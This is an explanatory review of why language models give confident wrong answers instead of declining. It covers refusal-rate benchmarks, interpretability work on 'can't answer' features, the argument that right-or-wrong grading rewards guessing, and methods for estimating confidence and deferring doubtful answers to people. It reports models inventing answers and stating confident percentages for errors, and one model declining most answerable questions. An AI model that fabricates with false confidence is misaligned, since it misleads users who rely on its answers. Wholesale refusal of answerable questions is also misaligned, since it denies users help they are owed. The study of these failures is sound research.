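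When the right answer was among the options, one model never declined to answer, the Gemini models declined about 6 per cent of the time, the Claude models between 36 and 49 per cent, and ChatGPT Astra 63 per cent. Removing the right answer raised these rates by only 5 points on average and 11 at most, and the rise was statistically significant for just two of the eight models. So with the right answer removed, the Gemini models still chose a wrong option more than 80 per cent of the time, and Astra did so at least a quarter of the time.

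How often a model declined therefore depended much more on the model than on whether it could have been right. Similarly, the Air New England first officer could learn nothing from his captain's silence, because the captain was always silent. The result also fits badly with Gemini 4 Carbon's good score on AA-Omniscience. The Gemini versions may differ, or models may be more likely to answer when given a list of options than when asked an open question.

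*PhantomBench* (2026) asked models about terms and entities that don't exist. On average, six small models made up an answer 33.4 per cent of the time when asked what the thing meant, and answered wrongly 16.2 per cent of the time when asked whether it existed. If both kinds of question covered the same inventions, then for at least one invention in six, a model made up a meaning for something it would have said didn't exist if asked directly.

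The rates behind the averages vary widely, from 7.3 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3 per cent for Gemma 3. These are older models, so their rates are a poor guide to those of late 2026 models. But in the benchmark, models that declined more often on invented concepts also tended to decline more often on real ones.

*DeclineCraft* (2026) tested models on events after their training, using questions written from web pages newer than the models. Without a search tool, the most accurate model, GPT-OSS 120B, got 19.8 per cent right, and GPT-4.1 got 15.5 per cent. Both attempted most of the questions, so most of their attempts were wrong. Their correct answers were presumably informed guesses, since some new events can be inferred from old facts.

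The benchmark counts a reply as declining if the model says it doesn't know or denies the premise, for example by claiming that the event never took place. Such denials made up 32.4 per cent of all replies to these questions without search, and 13.8 per cent when the model could search once. A denial is better than an invented detail, but the event may well have happened after the model's training ended. The denial is then another confident error, and a user who doesn't know when training ended could easily believe it.

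### How a familiar name suppresses "I can't answer"

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced one way a model comes to answer when it should decline. They studied the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. Individual neurons in such a model are hard to interpret because each is involved in many unrelated tasks, so the researchers built an approximate copy of the model that replaces the neurons with 30 million *features*. A feature is a pattern of activity that often corresponds to something a person can name, such as a sport. The researchers traced how features strengthened or weakened one another on the way to an answer, then checked their findings by turning some features up or down in the original model.

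One test used the name Michael Batkin, which Haiku has no information about. When Haiku simply continues the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it writes "Pickleball", because a sentence like that normally ends with a sport. In its normal role as an assistant, it responds with an apology and a statement that it has no definite record of him.

Inside the model, features related to sport promote naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighs them. This group is on by default because the features that drive it are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen the group further.

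When the question is about Michael Jordan, features connected with him activate others that mark a known person or a known answer. These weaken the "can't answer" group, and the model replies "Basketball". Lindsey and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the strength of the "known answer" features. When they turned them up in the Batkin question, the model named a sport apparently at random, sometimes chess. Turning them down in the Jordan question sometimes led to replies such as "Underspecified".

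The error occurs when the model recognizes a name but lacks the requested fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous image-recognition paper that he did not write. Some of the "known" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they reduced the activity of the "can't answer" group. When the researchers strongly suppressed these "known" features, the model eventually declined to answer. It declined without any intervention when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors.

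The model therefore has something like a built-in familiarity detector, but it responds to whether the name is familiar rather than whether the fact is. A familiar name is a fair sign that the model knows the fact, except when the user asks about an obscure detail of a well-known person. If this mechanism is common, questions about minor details of fairly famous subjects should be the riskiest and questions about complete strangers should be safer, which is probably the reverse of what a user would expect.

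Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are the successes. To change the model's answers, they had to push features far beyond their normal activity, and turning up the "unknown name" features was not enough to make it decline the Jordan question. They take this to mean that they have found only part of the mechanism. The evidence also comes from a single small model, now two years old. The account doesn't readily explain the PhantomBench errors, because a newly invented name shouldn't be familiar to a model unless it resembles a real one.

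Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, offer a rival account based on ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They compare two scores from just before a model writes its first word, the highest for any word that could begin a refusal and the highest for any other word. The difference, Δ, is positive when the model leans towards answering. Its sign matched whether the model then answered or refused 97.6 per cent of the time.

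Δ was usually lower for unanswerable questions and separated them from answerable ones with an average AUROC of 0.81, so the models did carry information about which questions they couldn't answer. But Δ was still positive for 27 per cent of the unanswerable questions, meaning the leading answer word was more probable than the leading refusal word. This share ranged from 11 per cent for the best model to 41 per cent for the worst. In one example Δ was 3.25, which makes the answer word about 26 times as probable as the refusal word.

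They then traced this to about 5 per cent of each model's components. Components that promote answering act in the earlier layers, and those that promote declining act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision. Even multiplying the effect of the late components by 1,000 barely reduced the wrong attempts, while multiplying the effect of the early ones by ten almost eliminated refusals of answerable questions.

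Haiku refuses by default and familiarity cancels the refusal, whereas in these models the answer builds up first and the refusal comes too late. Both accounts could be true, since the models and the questions differ. Two of the three question sets that Nguyen and colleagues used test whether a supplied passage contains the answer, which has little to do with famous names. In both accounts, some information inside the model indicates that it lacks the answer, but this information doesn't control the reply. Researchers can try to read it directly with probes, which the next section covers.

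### Why training produces guesses

Neither circuit explains why a model tends so strongly to answer. Kalai and colleagues trace this tendency to the two stages of training.

 

The first stage, *pretraining*, fits the model to a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that it produces errors even if every statement in that text is true. They imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are false ones picked at random, and the task is to label each as valid or not. A language model can take this test because it gives every statement a probability. It accepts a statement if the probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements, and rejects it otherwise. With |V| for the number of valid statements, the result is

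error rate of the model's own statements ≥ 2 × (share of the test it mislabels) − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration and is small after ordinary pretraining. The factor of 2 comes from how the test is built. Each false statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. If the model accepts a false statement, it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, so the statement appears in the model's output more than twice as often as in the test. If the model rejects true statements instead, the probability missing from them must go to other statements, mostly false ones.

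Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that it hasn't learned. Each person has 364 wrong dates for one right date, which makes |V|/|E| tiny. When birthdays can't be learned, labelling a date right or wrong is close to a coin toss, and the lower limit on errors approaches 100 per cent. The share of facts that appear only once in a text is a standard estimate of how much the text leaves out. So if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) made this argument for patternless facts, and the 2025 version extends it to questions and to replies of "I don't know".

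The proof covers only models that fit their training text well. A model that always declines to answer makes no errors, but it is useless as a model of language. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* therefore argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, even though some questions will always be unanswerable. A later stage of training could teach the model to decline those questions.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards a guess

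In the second stage, *post-training*, developers turn the pretrained model into an assistant. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers tune the model to do well on tests that penalize caution. They examined ten popular benchmarks, including the science test GPQA, the programming test SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit, but under its rubric "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

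Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of being right. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess earns 0.2 points on average and "I don't know" earns 0. Under this scoring, a guess never scores worse than declining, however unlikely it is to be right. If a wrong answer loses one point, as on AA-Omniscience, the same guess averages 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points, so declining scores higher.

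Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in the instructions and penalizing wrong answers by t/(1 − t). An answer with probability c of being right then has an expected score of c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero exactly when c is greater than t.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score of a 20% guess | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0 | 20% |
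| 1 | −0.6 | 50% |
| 3 | −2.2 | 75% |
| 9 | −7.0 | 90% |

(The paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75 per cent target, but its formula gives 3.) The paper recommends adding these targets to the established benchmarks, because a separate hallucination test has little influence if every prominent leaderboard still rewards guessing.

The arithmetic is correct, but it shows only which strategy is best. Showing that grading is the main reason current models guess would require comparing otherwise identical models trained under different scoring rules. The birthday example also suggests a problem with the remedy, because DeepSeek-V3 was explicitly told to answer only if it knew, and it guessed three times. A stated target can help only if the model has a usable estimate of its own chances of being right and has been trained to act on that estimate.

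Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that sorting replies into right, wrong and "I don't know" ignores hedged answers, clarifying questions and the difference between minor and serious errors. Some errors aren't guesses about missing facts. For example, in ten attempts DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", although the word was in the question.

Some evidence suggests that scoring rules matter. Artificial Analysis included AA-Omniscience in the overall index that it uses to rank models, so developers have had a reason to care about a test that penalises errors. The top score rose from 4.8 to 44 in ten months, which fits the theory, but models also gained knowledge in that time, and the scores alone can't separate the two effects.

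### What declining costs

Not all of the newest models decline much more often. GPT-5.5 declined or gave a partial answer on about 6 per cent of questions in April. Fable 5.1 did so on about 10 per cent in October, a small increase, while Carbon's rate was far higher at 37 per cent. The lowest hallucination rate on the leaderboard fell from 17 per cent in April to 4 per cent in October, but the questions changed between the two versions, so the comparison is rough.

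Carbon is more cautious than Fable 5.1. Out of 100 questions, it gives about 9 fewer right answers and about 17 fewer wrong ones. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer has no penalty, Fable scores 68 and Carbon 59. With a penalty of one point, Carbon scores 54 and Fable 46. Their scores are equal at a penalty of about 0.54, so a user should prefer Carbon if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. With a penalty of 9, which suits someone who wants to be 90 per cent sure of an answer, Carbon scores about 17 and Fable about −130.

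A model can decline many questions and lose few right answers. Naru News' *If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say “I don't know”?* (2026) describes OpenAI's 2025 comparison of two of its own models on short factual questions, without web search. One declined 52 per cent of the questions, got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong. The other declined 1 per cent, got 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong. By answering more often, the second model got 2 more right answers and 49 more wrong ones per 100 questions, yet it would rank higher on a test that counts only right answers.

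These were different models, so the figures don't show exactly what one model would lose by becoming more cautious. The loss can be large. Astra declined 63 per cent of the Arctic questions that had a right option, and it might have answered some of them correctly.

### How much a stated confidence adds

A model that answers anyway can still warn users if it also gives a confidence estimate. Users can ask for one as a percentage without specially training the model. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested this and nine other methods of estimating confidence on 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama and Qwen. They used questions from four factual collections and checked whether the confidence changes when the meaning of the answer changes.

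They ask this because a score can do well on the usual measures even if it doesn't depend on the answer. In a simulation, they gave each question a random difficulty between 0 and 1 and made each answer correct with a probability of 1 minus the difficulty. One of their estimators reported that probability regardless of which answer the model had given. It was almost perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.01, and had an AUROC of 0.83.

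Most of the real methods behaved somewhat like this estimator. Their confidence stayed steady, as it should, when the researchers reworded the instructions or rephrased the answer. But it also changed little between answers with different meanings, even though usually no more than one could be right. Xia and colleagues suggest that the methods make poor use of the information in the answer.

If such a score is low for difficult questions, a system can use it to defer those questions to a person, and at an AUROC of 0.83 this would catch a good share of the errors. The score is much less help to someone who wants to know whether a particular answer is right. A user who gets a wrong dissertation title with 80 per cent confidence, then finds another title elsewhere and asks about it, may well get 80 per cent again.

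## Ways to read doubt from a language model, and whether they survive new subjects

Engineers can look for signs that a language model's answer might be wrong in several ways. They can ask the model for a percentage showing how sure it is, read the probabilities of the words in the answer, ask the same question several times and compare the answers, or fit a small classifier to the model's internal activity. They can also train the model until its stated percentage matches how often it is right. Each method can work on the questions its designers tried and then fail on a new subject, where people most need the warning.

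### The probability of the words

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. If the three tokens of an answer had probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the probability of that exact wording would be their product, 0.36. Long answers get tiny products even when every token is likely, so engineers usually take the geometric mean instead, which here is the cube root of 0.36, or about 0.71.

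This score takes almost no extra computation, but it is weak. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, measured it on nine open reasoning models, which write out their working (a *thinking trace*) before they answer. Over five sets of maths and factual questions, the average AUROC was 0.655 for the probability of the whole response and 0.622 for the final answer alone. The second figure is probably low because the working has usually reached the answer already, so the model gives the last few tokens a probability near 1 whether or not the working was sound.

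One variant in Xia and colleagues' comparison is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and use the probability of the token "True" as the score. This avoids one flaw of the basic score, in which the probability of a single answer is split among all the ways of wording it.

### Ten answers to one question

A model normally picks each token partly at random, in proportion to its probability, so the same question can get different answers. *Sampling agreement* is the share of repeated answers that match. *Semantic entropy*, which Farquhar and colleagues used in 2024 to detect invented answers, first sorts the answers into groups by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other. If p_i is the share of answers in group i, the score is

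H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened, and the right answer is 1912. Software sends the question ten times and raises an alarm if the entropy of the answers is above 1 bit. The table shows three invented outcomes.

| Ten answers | Right? | Entropy | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1912 every time, in three different wordings | yes | 0 bits | no |
| 1911 three times, 1908 and 1913 twice each, 1899, 1905 and 1920 once each | no | 2.45 bits | yes |
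| 1921 every time | no | 0 bits | no |

In the second row, the group of three answers contributes 0.52 bits, the two pairs 0.46 each and the three single answers 0.33 each. Without grouping, the first row could raise a false alarm. If four of its answers read "1912", three "in 1912" and three "It opened in 1912", comparing only the text would give 1.57 bits of entropy. The third row gets the same score as the first, although every answer in it is wrong. A model can repeat a mistake that is common in its training text as consistently as it repeats a fact.

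Models sometimes repeat the same wrong answer when asked again. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models from different families 100 trivia questions and drew three extra answers to each. One model made nine errors, and in four of them all three extra answers agreed with the first. The other made eight, two of them unanimous. When agreement is used as the confidence score, a unanimous error ties with the best-supported right answers, which limits the AUROC to at most 5/9 + ½ × 4/9, or 0.78, for the first model and 0.875 for the second. The measured values were 0.765 and 0.790.

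Three extra answers are a crude test of doubt, because a model that gives an answer only 70 per cent of the time will repeat it in all three about a third of the time. Zollo and colleagues drew 100 extra answers per question, and the share that matched the first had an average AUROC of 0.836. This is far better than token probability but takes about a hundred times the computing.

### Probes on the model's activity

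The last section described models that carried information about which questions they couldn't answer, though it did not control the reply. A *probe* is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum, that tries to read such information directly. To build one, an engineer runs the model on questions with known answers, records the list of numbers h that one of its layers produces for each, and marks the model's answers. The engineer then fits a list of weights v so that the score

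confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−v·h))

is high for right answers and low for wrong ones. If h were only three numbers long, say (2, −1, 0.5), and the weights were (0.8, 0.3, 1.0), the weighted sum would be 1.8 and the confidence 86 per cent.

A probe needs only one run of the model and can produce a score before the model writes anything. But it needs access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial model rarely have. Zollo and colleagues avoided this problem by feeding the question and answer to a separate open model and training the probe on that model's activity, which worked about as well.

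A probe's weights depend on the questions used to fit them, and fitting them well requires many marked answers. With about 400 marked answers per set of questions, Zollo and colleagues' probe had an average AUROC of 0.732, well below the AUROC for 100 repeated answers.

### Training a model to state its chance of being right

Developers can also train the model to state a useful confidence percentage with each answer. The model answers questions that software can mark, and loses (p − c)² points on each, where p is its stated confidence and c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average loss over many answers is the *Brier score*, which is lower when confidence is well calibrated and when it separates right answers from wrong ones.

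The average penalty is lowest when the model states its true chance of being right. If an answer has a 70 per cent chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.30 points for stating 100 per cent, 0.25 for 50 per cent and 0.21 for 70 per cent. A model could still avoid any penalty by always answering wrongly and stating 0 per cent, so developers also keep a reward for right answers.

### What ten models learned about their own accuracy

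Training of this kind could teach a model something general about its errors, or only how often it is right on the subjects it trained on. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) tried to find out which in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*. They used ten small open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Phi families. For each model, they trained a probe on the final layer, together with small adjustments to the model, to predict from the question alone how likely the original model was to answer correctly.

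The questions were multiple choice, and the models answered them without a thinking trace. About 10,000 came from MMLU-Pro, which covers academic subjects, and more than 100,000 from MedMCQA, which covers medicine. Yax and colleagues generated another 120,000 arithmetic questions. The academic and arithmetic questions came in versions with four and ten options, making five sets in all. The researchers kept whole categories out of training. For example, a model trained on surgery, pharmacology and 16 other medical categories was tested on ophthalmology, physiology and skin diseases. For arithmetic, they held out multiplication by a one-digit number but trained on one-digit addition and harder multiplication.

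They calculated two numbers for each question. *Accuracy* is the probability that the model gives to the right option. *Consistency* measures how concentrated its probabilities are, whichever option they favour:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

Here H is the entropy over the options and M is the number of options. Suppose a model gives 97 per cent to one of four options and 1 per cent to each of the others. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong, but its consistency is 0.88 in both cases.

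Before training, the models' written percentages had an average correlation of only 0.04 with their accuracy. After training, the probes' predictions had a correlation of 0.73 on the held-out categories, and the gain appeared for every model and every set of questions. Comparing written percentages with probes isn't exact, but the improvement is too large to dismiss.

However, the predictions tracked accuracy more closely on some subjects and consistency more closely on others. For one model, Qwen3.5-9B, confidence on the held-out medical categories correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). Its confidence was about right where it usually picked the correct option, but much too high where it reliably picked the same wrong one. It never predicted less than 25 per cent, the chance of guessing correctly among four options, although its accuracy on many questions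 was close to zero. On the held-out arithmetic, its confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

The table gives averages over all ten models. Each figure is the correlation of confidence with accuracy minus its correlation with consistency, so a negative number means confidence correlated more with consistency than with accuracy.

| Training questions | Test questions | Difference |
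|---|---|---|
| Academic or medical | all five sets | −0.13 |
| Arithmetic | arithmetic | +0.23 |
| Arithmetic | academic or medical | −0.14 |

Yax and colleagues then measured how far each of 38,581 test questions lay from the 100 most similar training questions, using a separate model that places texts with similar meanings close together. The further away a question was, the more closely the confidence matched consistency rather than accuracy. The correlation was clear (0.49) but left much of the variation unexplained.

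Consistency tracking appeared early in training. On the academic and medical questions, the models later learned to predict their accuracy on the training questions almost perfectly, but this skill did not extend to the held-out categories. Yax and colleagues compare it to the skill of an outside observer who has seen the model's scores. Such an observer could predict how the model will do on one-digit multiplication from its results on similar problems, but those results would help little in predicting its score in philosophy.

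A probe on the last layer might merely copy the answer probabilities, which the model calculates directly from that layer. A repeat of the experiment therefore placed the probe halfway through the network. The probe still tracked consistency, but the correlation with accuracy fell to 0.55, and the advantage for accuracy on arithmetic dropped from 0.27 to 0.02. The consistency signal is therefore present well before the model calculates its answer.

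### A missing alarm on a new subject

An invented example shows the effect on a system that defers uncertain answers to a person. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions on a familiar subject. It is consistent on 700, of which 600 are right, and inconsistent on 300, of which 100 are right. If the system defers the inconsistent answers, a person sees 200 of the 300 errors. On a new subject, the model is again consistent on 700 questions, but only 350 of those answers are right. The person still sees 200 errors among 300 deferred answers, but there are now 550 errors in total. Someone monitoring only the number of deferrals would not notice that the model had become much less reliable.

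Consistency is still useful in a new subject. It had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy on unfamiliar medical categories, and Yax and colleagues stress that it was the signal that did carry over. They also argue that errors made with high consistency may be undetectable from inside the model. They cite a 2021 experiment in which Baptiste Caziot and Pascal Mamassian found that people's confidence in what they see follows their self-consistency more closely than their accuracy, so a person who misreads a shape the same way every time may also be confident.

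Meyer and colleagues' results are a reason to doubt that errors a model repeats every time it is asked are always undetectable. They asked each model, without any special training, to write a percentage with its answer, and this confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 for one model and 0.937 for the other. Those figures would have been impossible if every repeated error had received as much confidence as the best right answers, so at least some of these errors must have received less. But there were only 17 errors in total, and asking about the same answers again in equivalent words moved the confidence by 4 to 8 points on average and pushed it across a threshold of 80 per cent in 4 to 9 per cent of cases.

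The experiment by Yax and colleagues also has limits. The models were small and compressed to fit on one processor, and they answered fixed-choice questions without writing out their reasoning. The adjusted copy of a model could predict accuracy but no longer answer questions, so a system would need the original as well. The results are correlations, which don't directly show how many errors a given threshold would catch.

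### Confidence trained on maths, then tested on trivia

Three recent methods reportedly give better confidence estimates on questions unlike those used in training. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trained two Cohere model designs, with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters, on about 30,000 maths problems. The models learned to state their confidence as a percentage before the thinking trace and again after the answer.

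The two percentages have different targets. If a model solves a problem in six of eight attempts, the first percentage should be 75 every time, because at that point nothing distinguishes one attempt from another. The second should be 100 after each right answer and 0 after each wrong one. When Finlay and colleagues swapped the two targets, calibration on unfamiliar questions got worse for both models.

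They tested the second percentage on new maths problems and three other sets: GPQA (difficult multiple-choice science questions), TriviaQA (general trivia) and SimpleQA (short factual questions that these models nearly always got wrong). The table compares the 30-billion-parameter model with the same model trained only for right answers. ECE is in percentage points.

| Test | Right answers with CALIBER | ECE, right answers only | ECE, CALIBER | AUROC, right answers only | AUROC, CALIBER |
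|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New maths problems | 82% | 16.2 | 2.2 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| GPQA | 58% | 40.0 | 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| TriviaQA | 57% | 41.8 | 11.1 | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| SimpleQA | 5% | 94.2 | 39.9 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

CALIBER improved both calibration and discrimination compared with training for right answers alone, even on trivia questions that have little in common with maths. Its advantage over other ways of training confidence was mainly in calibration. One of these methods had a slightly higher AUROC than CALIBER on each of the three unfamiliar sets, although CALIBER had the lowest calibration error on two of them. Another had an ECE of only 2.3 points on the maths problems but an AUROC of 0.51. It gave nearly the same confidence to every answer, like the hypothetical Model A in the first section.

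On GPQA, CALIBER cut the smaller model's ECE from 41.9 points before any confidence training to 9.3, but its AUROC barely changed, from 0.584 to 0.585. The model's confidence had become a fair estimate of how often it was right overall, but was no better at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones.

On SimpleQA, the most severe test, only 5 per cent of the larger model's answers were right, and its ECE of 39.9 points implies an average confidence of about 45 per cent. Its Brier score was 0.214, worse than the roughly 0.05 it would have scored by stating 5 per cent every time. Filtering out answers below a confidence threshold would help little. If the scores for right and wrong answers formed two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.67 would mean that a threshold low enough to keep half of the right answers also kept about a quarter of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the user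 would receive about 25 right ones and 250 wrong ones.

A simulation by Xia and colleagues showed that a score based only on the difficulty of the question can reach an AUROC at least this high. Finlay and colleagues checked whether confidence responded to the answer and found a small response. On the unfamiliar sets, the smaller model's stated confidence rose by an average of 5 percentage points between the first statement and the second when its answer was right, and fell by 4 when it was wrong.

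They didn't test whether the trained confidence follows accuracy or consistency. Yax and colleagues' results suggest that consistency explains much of the transfer from maths to trivia, because consistency can be measured on any subject and agreement among repeated answers already separates right answers from wrong ones fairly well on trivia.

### Learning from pairs of answers

Zollo and colleagues train on consistency, so they do not need answers marked right or wrong. Their method, BASC, asks a model each practice question twice and records whether the two answers agree. Each pair gives only a yes or no, so the rate comes from many pairs. If 100 answers have similar scores and 80 of them match a second attempt, an answer with that score is about 80 per cent consistent.

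The main version of BASC fits a probe to predict agreement, then converts the probe's scores into percentages with a non-decreasing step function fitted to a separate group of pairs. In use, the model answers each question only once. On questions of the same kind as the practice ones, BASC had an average ECE of 8.3 points, compared with 19.7 for token probability, but its AUROC was only slightly higher, at 0.685 compared with 0.655. With five practice answers per question instead of two, the AUROC was 0.708. A simpler version that only rescales token probabilities had a lower ECE of 6.9, but its AUROC was no better than that of the original probabilities.

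The shift tests were mostly mild. In one, the researchers practised on maths problems in some languages and tested on others, for instance practising on the Romance languages in a set of eight and testing on the rest. In other tests, they switched between two collections of maths problems or among three collections of science and general-knowledge questions. The table shows the average ECE, in points. The method in the last column needs no practice questions, so a difference between practice and test questions cannot affect it.

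| Change between practice and test | Token probability | BASC | 100 repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 13.5 | 7.6 | 4.5 |
| Maths collection | 10.1 | 9.5 | 3.5 |
| Factual questions | 29.0 | 15.7 | 14.1 |

BASC improved calibration in every row, though barely in the second. The simpler rescaling method did worse than uncorrected token probabilities when the maths collection changed, at 14.0 points against 10.1, so its advantage depended on familiar questions. The shift tests were measured by ECE and Brier score, and the Brier scores, where lower is better, suggest only a modest gain in usefulness. On the factual questions BASC scored 0.244, against 0.315 for token probability, but putting 50 per cent on every answer would score 0.25.

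BASC has the weakness shown in the third row of the bridge example, and Zollo and colleagues acknowledge that a model that is consistently wrong will get high confidence. They prove that BASC's confidence approaches the model's true consistency as practice questions accumulate, provided that later questions come from the same source, but they make no such guarantee about correctness.

### Spreading out the probabilities

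Temperature scaling often did well on familiar pictures but had trouble with badly damaged ones, and it has the same trouble with language models. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) adjusted the model as well as its temperature, seeking a correction that would survive a change of questions. Their method, CALM, gives every token its own temperature and offset. An inner step trains the model to predict right answers under the current settings. An outer step changes the settings to spread probability more evenly on separate questions, without needing their answers. Such nested training is called *bilevel optimisation*.

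In one study, four chat models were trained on general instructions and tested on multiple-choice questions from school, medical and other exams. All four had already been trained on human preferences, which tends to make models overconfident.

| Model | ECE before | Temperature scaling | CALM | Accuracy before and after CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 17.8 | 25.1 | 10.5 | 66.8% and 64.5% |
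| Vicuna-7B | 5.8 | 9.5 | 3.8 | 44.7% and 45.0% |
| OLMo 2-7B | 11.2 | 6.1 | 8.8 | 59.7% and 59.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 33.5 | 27.4 | 8.2 | 59.8% and 51.6% |

CALM improved calibration on every model, while ordinary temperature scaling worsened it on two. But Mistral lost eight points of accuracy with CALM, despite Jin and colleagues' claim that the method preserves accuracy. Results for Mistral and Llama also varied noticeably between runs.

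A further test used short factual questions with open answers, with one collection for training and another for testing. Confidence was the share of repeated answers with the same meaning. CALM reduced the average calibration error from 8.5 to 6.7 points, but OLMo 2 did not improve. This is a milder shift, since the format and type of question stayed the same.

Jin and colleagues scored the method by calibration error and accuracy, so the results don't show whether it improves discrimination between right and wrong answers. The method doesn't aim directly at that, because spreading out the probabilities lowers confidence in both. They accept that too much spreading could blur the difference between right and wrong answers, so the inner step keeps training the model on right answers.

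### How far the charge of equal confidence holds

Schneier and Sanders claim that models are just as confident when wrong as when right. Judging by AUROC, this is sometimes literally true of the percentages models write. In Finlay and colleagues' experiment, the 30-billion-parameter model trained only for right answers scored between 0.50 and 0.53 on all four tests. It had scored between 0.58 and 0.63 before that training, so the training removed a weak signal. The rewards that encourage models to guess may therefore also make the percentages they state less informative.

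But the claim is wrong about models in general, and about what an engineer can extract from one. The two models in Meyer and colleagues' small trial wrote informative percentages without special training. Zollo and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.836 from repeated answers, compared with only 0.635 from the same models' written percentages. In CALIBER, confidence training restored a good part of the missing signal, including on trivia. Most of these results come from small models. The studies by Yax, Finlay, Zollo and Jin and their colleagues used none with more than 30 billion parameters, and the largest commercial systems may differ.

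The claim is closest to true for errors that a model repeats. Consistency scores miss these errors because they treat repeated answers as reliable, and Yax and colleagues' trained predictions rated them far too likely to be correct on subjects outside their training. How common these errors are seems to depend on the subject. In Zollo and colleagues' main tests, agreement among 100 answers was off by 3.7 points on maths and 14.4 on factual questions, probably because calculation slips give different results on each attempt, while a misremembered date stays the same.

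## Thinking time in reasoning models as a sign of doubt

Reasoning models write much more before answering some questions than others. The thinking trace can run to thousands of tokens, and the wait this causes is a language model's closest equivalent to a person's pause. The length of the trace is also easy to measure, since software only has to count tokens, whereas the stronger scores in the last section needed repeated answers, special training or access to the model's internals.

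### Handing the longest traces to a person

Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Fail Fast, or Ask*, tested whether the token count could be used to decide which questions go to a person. They gave three reasoning models 500 questions with numerical answers from the hardest level of MATH, a collection of competition problems. To defer 10 per cent of the questions, for example, they sent a human expert the ones that had the longest 10 per cent of a model's responses. They then measured the error rate among the remaining answers.

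| Model | Average response | Average time | Errors, no deferral | Errors among the remaining answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 10,800 tokens | 126 seconds | 2.8% | 1% or less, after deferring 7.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 9,800 tokens | 90 seconds | 5.8% | about 3%, after deferring 20% |
| OpenAI o3 | 2,200 tokens | 68 seconds | 3.8% | no improvement |

Qwen3's 2.8 per cent error rate amounts to 14 wrong answers. After the 38 or so longest responses went to the expert, the error rate among the rest was 1 or 0.5 per cent (Zellinger and Thomson give both figures), which means two to five errors. So the longest 38 contained 9 to 12 of the 14 errors, whereas 38 random responses would contain about one. Response length was therefore a strong signal of error here, although with so few errors, a handful of different answers would change the result noticeably.

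Deferring DeepSeek R1's 100 longest responses raised its accuracy from 94 to 97 per cent, but most of the gain came from the longest 38, which contained about 11 of its 29 errors. The next 62 contained only about six more. Deferring the longest responses did not help o3 at all. Its accuracy fell on long responses, but less steeply than the other models' did. Zellinger and Thomson speculate that OpenAI's proprietary training of the thinking process has weakened the link between length and doubt.

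Zellinger and Thomson assume that the expert answers instantly and is always right. But Qwen3 got roughly 70 to 75 per cent of those 38 questions right, so a person who did no better on them would not improve accuracy. Questions that are hard for the model may well be hard for people too, and Zellinger and Thomson recommend choosing experts based only on how they do on difficult questions.

Software can warn the user as soon as a trace passes the limit, before any answer appears, but by then the user has already waited a long time. To shorten the wait, Zellinger and Thomson first send each question to Llama 3.1 405B, a faster model without a thinking trace. Depending on the probability Llama gives to its own answer being true, the system returns that answer, passes the question to the reasoning model or sends it straight to a person. When Llama handled half the questions, the average time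 fell by 26 per cent for DeepSeek R1 and 28 per cent for Qwen3, and accuracy fell by about 3 per cent. The time saved was less than they expected because Llama answered the easy questions, leaving the reasoning model with those that produce long traces.

### Why more thinking can help and still mark errors

Long reasoning traces tend to accompany errors, even though forcing a model to think for longer often improves its accuracy. Zellinger and Thomson attribute this to the model writing more on harder questions when it sets its own trace length. They compare it to a hospital that gives its strongest drug only to the sickest patients, who then die more often than the others even if the drug works.

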